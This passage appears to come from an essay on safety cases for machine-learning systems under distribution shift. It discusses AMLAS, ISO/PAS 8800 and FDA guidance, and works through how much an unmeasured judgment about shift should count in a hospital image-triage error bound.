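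In the stop-sign example, the training pictures come from Germany and the car will drive in the UK, so the developers remove signs that UK roads don't have. They argue that a different camera is acceptable because its performance is comparable. They also find the level of fog at which the detector stops meeting its requirement, and argue that normal operation will stay below it. These arguments about T are reasonable, but even together they don't bound the target error.

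AMLAS also recommends final test data that over-represent difficult cases. Such data help find failures, but if testers pick the cases by hand, the share of mistakes cannot serve as the source error in B · Err_S(h). If developers instead draw cases at random within each cell and record the proportions, the enriched test set can both help find failures and serve as S. Raising portable intensive-care images from 0.5% to 10% of the test set would lower their density ratio from 40 to 2.

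*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticizes AMLAS because the evidence it requires is complex to produce and validate, and few tools exist to automate the process.

The main specification for AI in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). According to its introduction, uses of AI are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Each project must build its own argument, and the specification includes a clause on re-evaluating that argument periodically.

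In Hawkins's worked example of ISO/PAS 8800, the developers state their assumption about shift by defining the input space, which combines the design domain with the technical properties of the pictures. If the detector meets its requirements in only part of that space, they must tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle, which can then impose a condition such as not driving in thick fog. Like the design domain, this definition covers which inputs may occur but not how often.

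Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer of medical AI can submit a plan that describes future changes to its software, how it will develop and validate them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The FDA issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025.

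Such a plan covers changes to the software, but a new scanner or patient group changes T without changing the software. FDA wants the device to remain safe and effective "across the intended use populations", which is a statement about T. But none of the plan's three parts, as FDA defines them, limits how far those populations may differ from the test data.

FDA's broader *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published as a draft in January 2025, covers the whole life of a device. According to *AI as health care*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, FDA expects in this draft validation across representative populations and monitoring after sale for problems such as drift. In August 2026, FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. Monitoring shortens the time a hospital must rely on an assumption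 of stability.

Safety cases for language models face the same problem when they rely on a classifier to screen messages. Sandoval and Topcu's central claim is that their screening system's verdicts agree with the deployer's policy at least a stated share of the time, even as traffic changes. Without labels, they estimate the error rate by averaging the estimated probability that each verdict is wrong, which they say works when those estimates are calibrated to current traffic. A shift breaks that calibration if verdicts with the same estimate become wrong more often. Sandoval and Topcu also warn that their monitor can miss a fall in agreement that leaves its event counts unchanged. Their treatment of shift is more exact than AMLAS requires.

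### Whether to include a number that rests on judgment

Three quarters of the 4% in the triage argument comes from η, which nobody measured, so the total may not belong in a safety case.

One objection is that the total looks like a measurement. The source test and the cell counts have confidence levels, but the 3% is a judgment and has none, and a hospital manager who reads "4.4%" may not know that. Developers also know which total they need before they ask for the judgment. A claim that at most 5% of accepted images are wrong allows 4.5% of all images to be accepted and wrong, so it holds for any η up to 3.5%. An estimate of 3% falls just under that limit, which looks suspiciously convenient.

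A second objection is that error rates leave out some hazards. Paterson and colleagues stress that a safety claim differs from a performance claim because it depends on the system's role and the hazards around it. They mention an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose deployment revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, which a bound on wrong diagnoses would not cover because the diagnosis was right.

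Choosing a target error rate is also difficult in practice. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI components. According to the paper, no one has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

But an argument that the new hospital is "sufficiently similar" still contains the same guess about η, without stating how large a change would defeat the argument. The calculation also shows that developers should spend their money on target labels, because source tests cannot reduce η. And it gives critics specific numbers to challenge. A radiologist who knows that the new hospital uses its portable machines mainly in intensive care can argue that 3% is too low, and an audit can prove the total wrong.

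Some safety engineers would argue both that the error rate meets a numerical target and that the developers have reduced the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The second claim can cover hazards such as the badly marked tissue, but it does not help with η, which is part of the first claim.

The safety case can defend the 5% figure if it states it as a conditional: if η is at most 3.5%, at most 5% of accepted images are wrong. It then needs to defend the condition separately, giving the experts' names, their reasons and a review date. ISO/PAS 8800 allows for this, since it has a clause on the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments.

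The hospital can also limit how long it relies on that judgment. It can run the classifier in the background while radiologists read every image as before, without seeing its output, and use their readings as audit labels. At 300 accepted images a day, 3,000 labels take ten days. If the classifier makes 30 mistakes on those images, the audit bound of 1.4% replaces the 4.4%, as long as the radiologists' readings are correct. The staff then need to judge only whether their own hospital has changed since those ten days, rather than how two hospitals differ.
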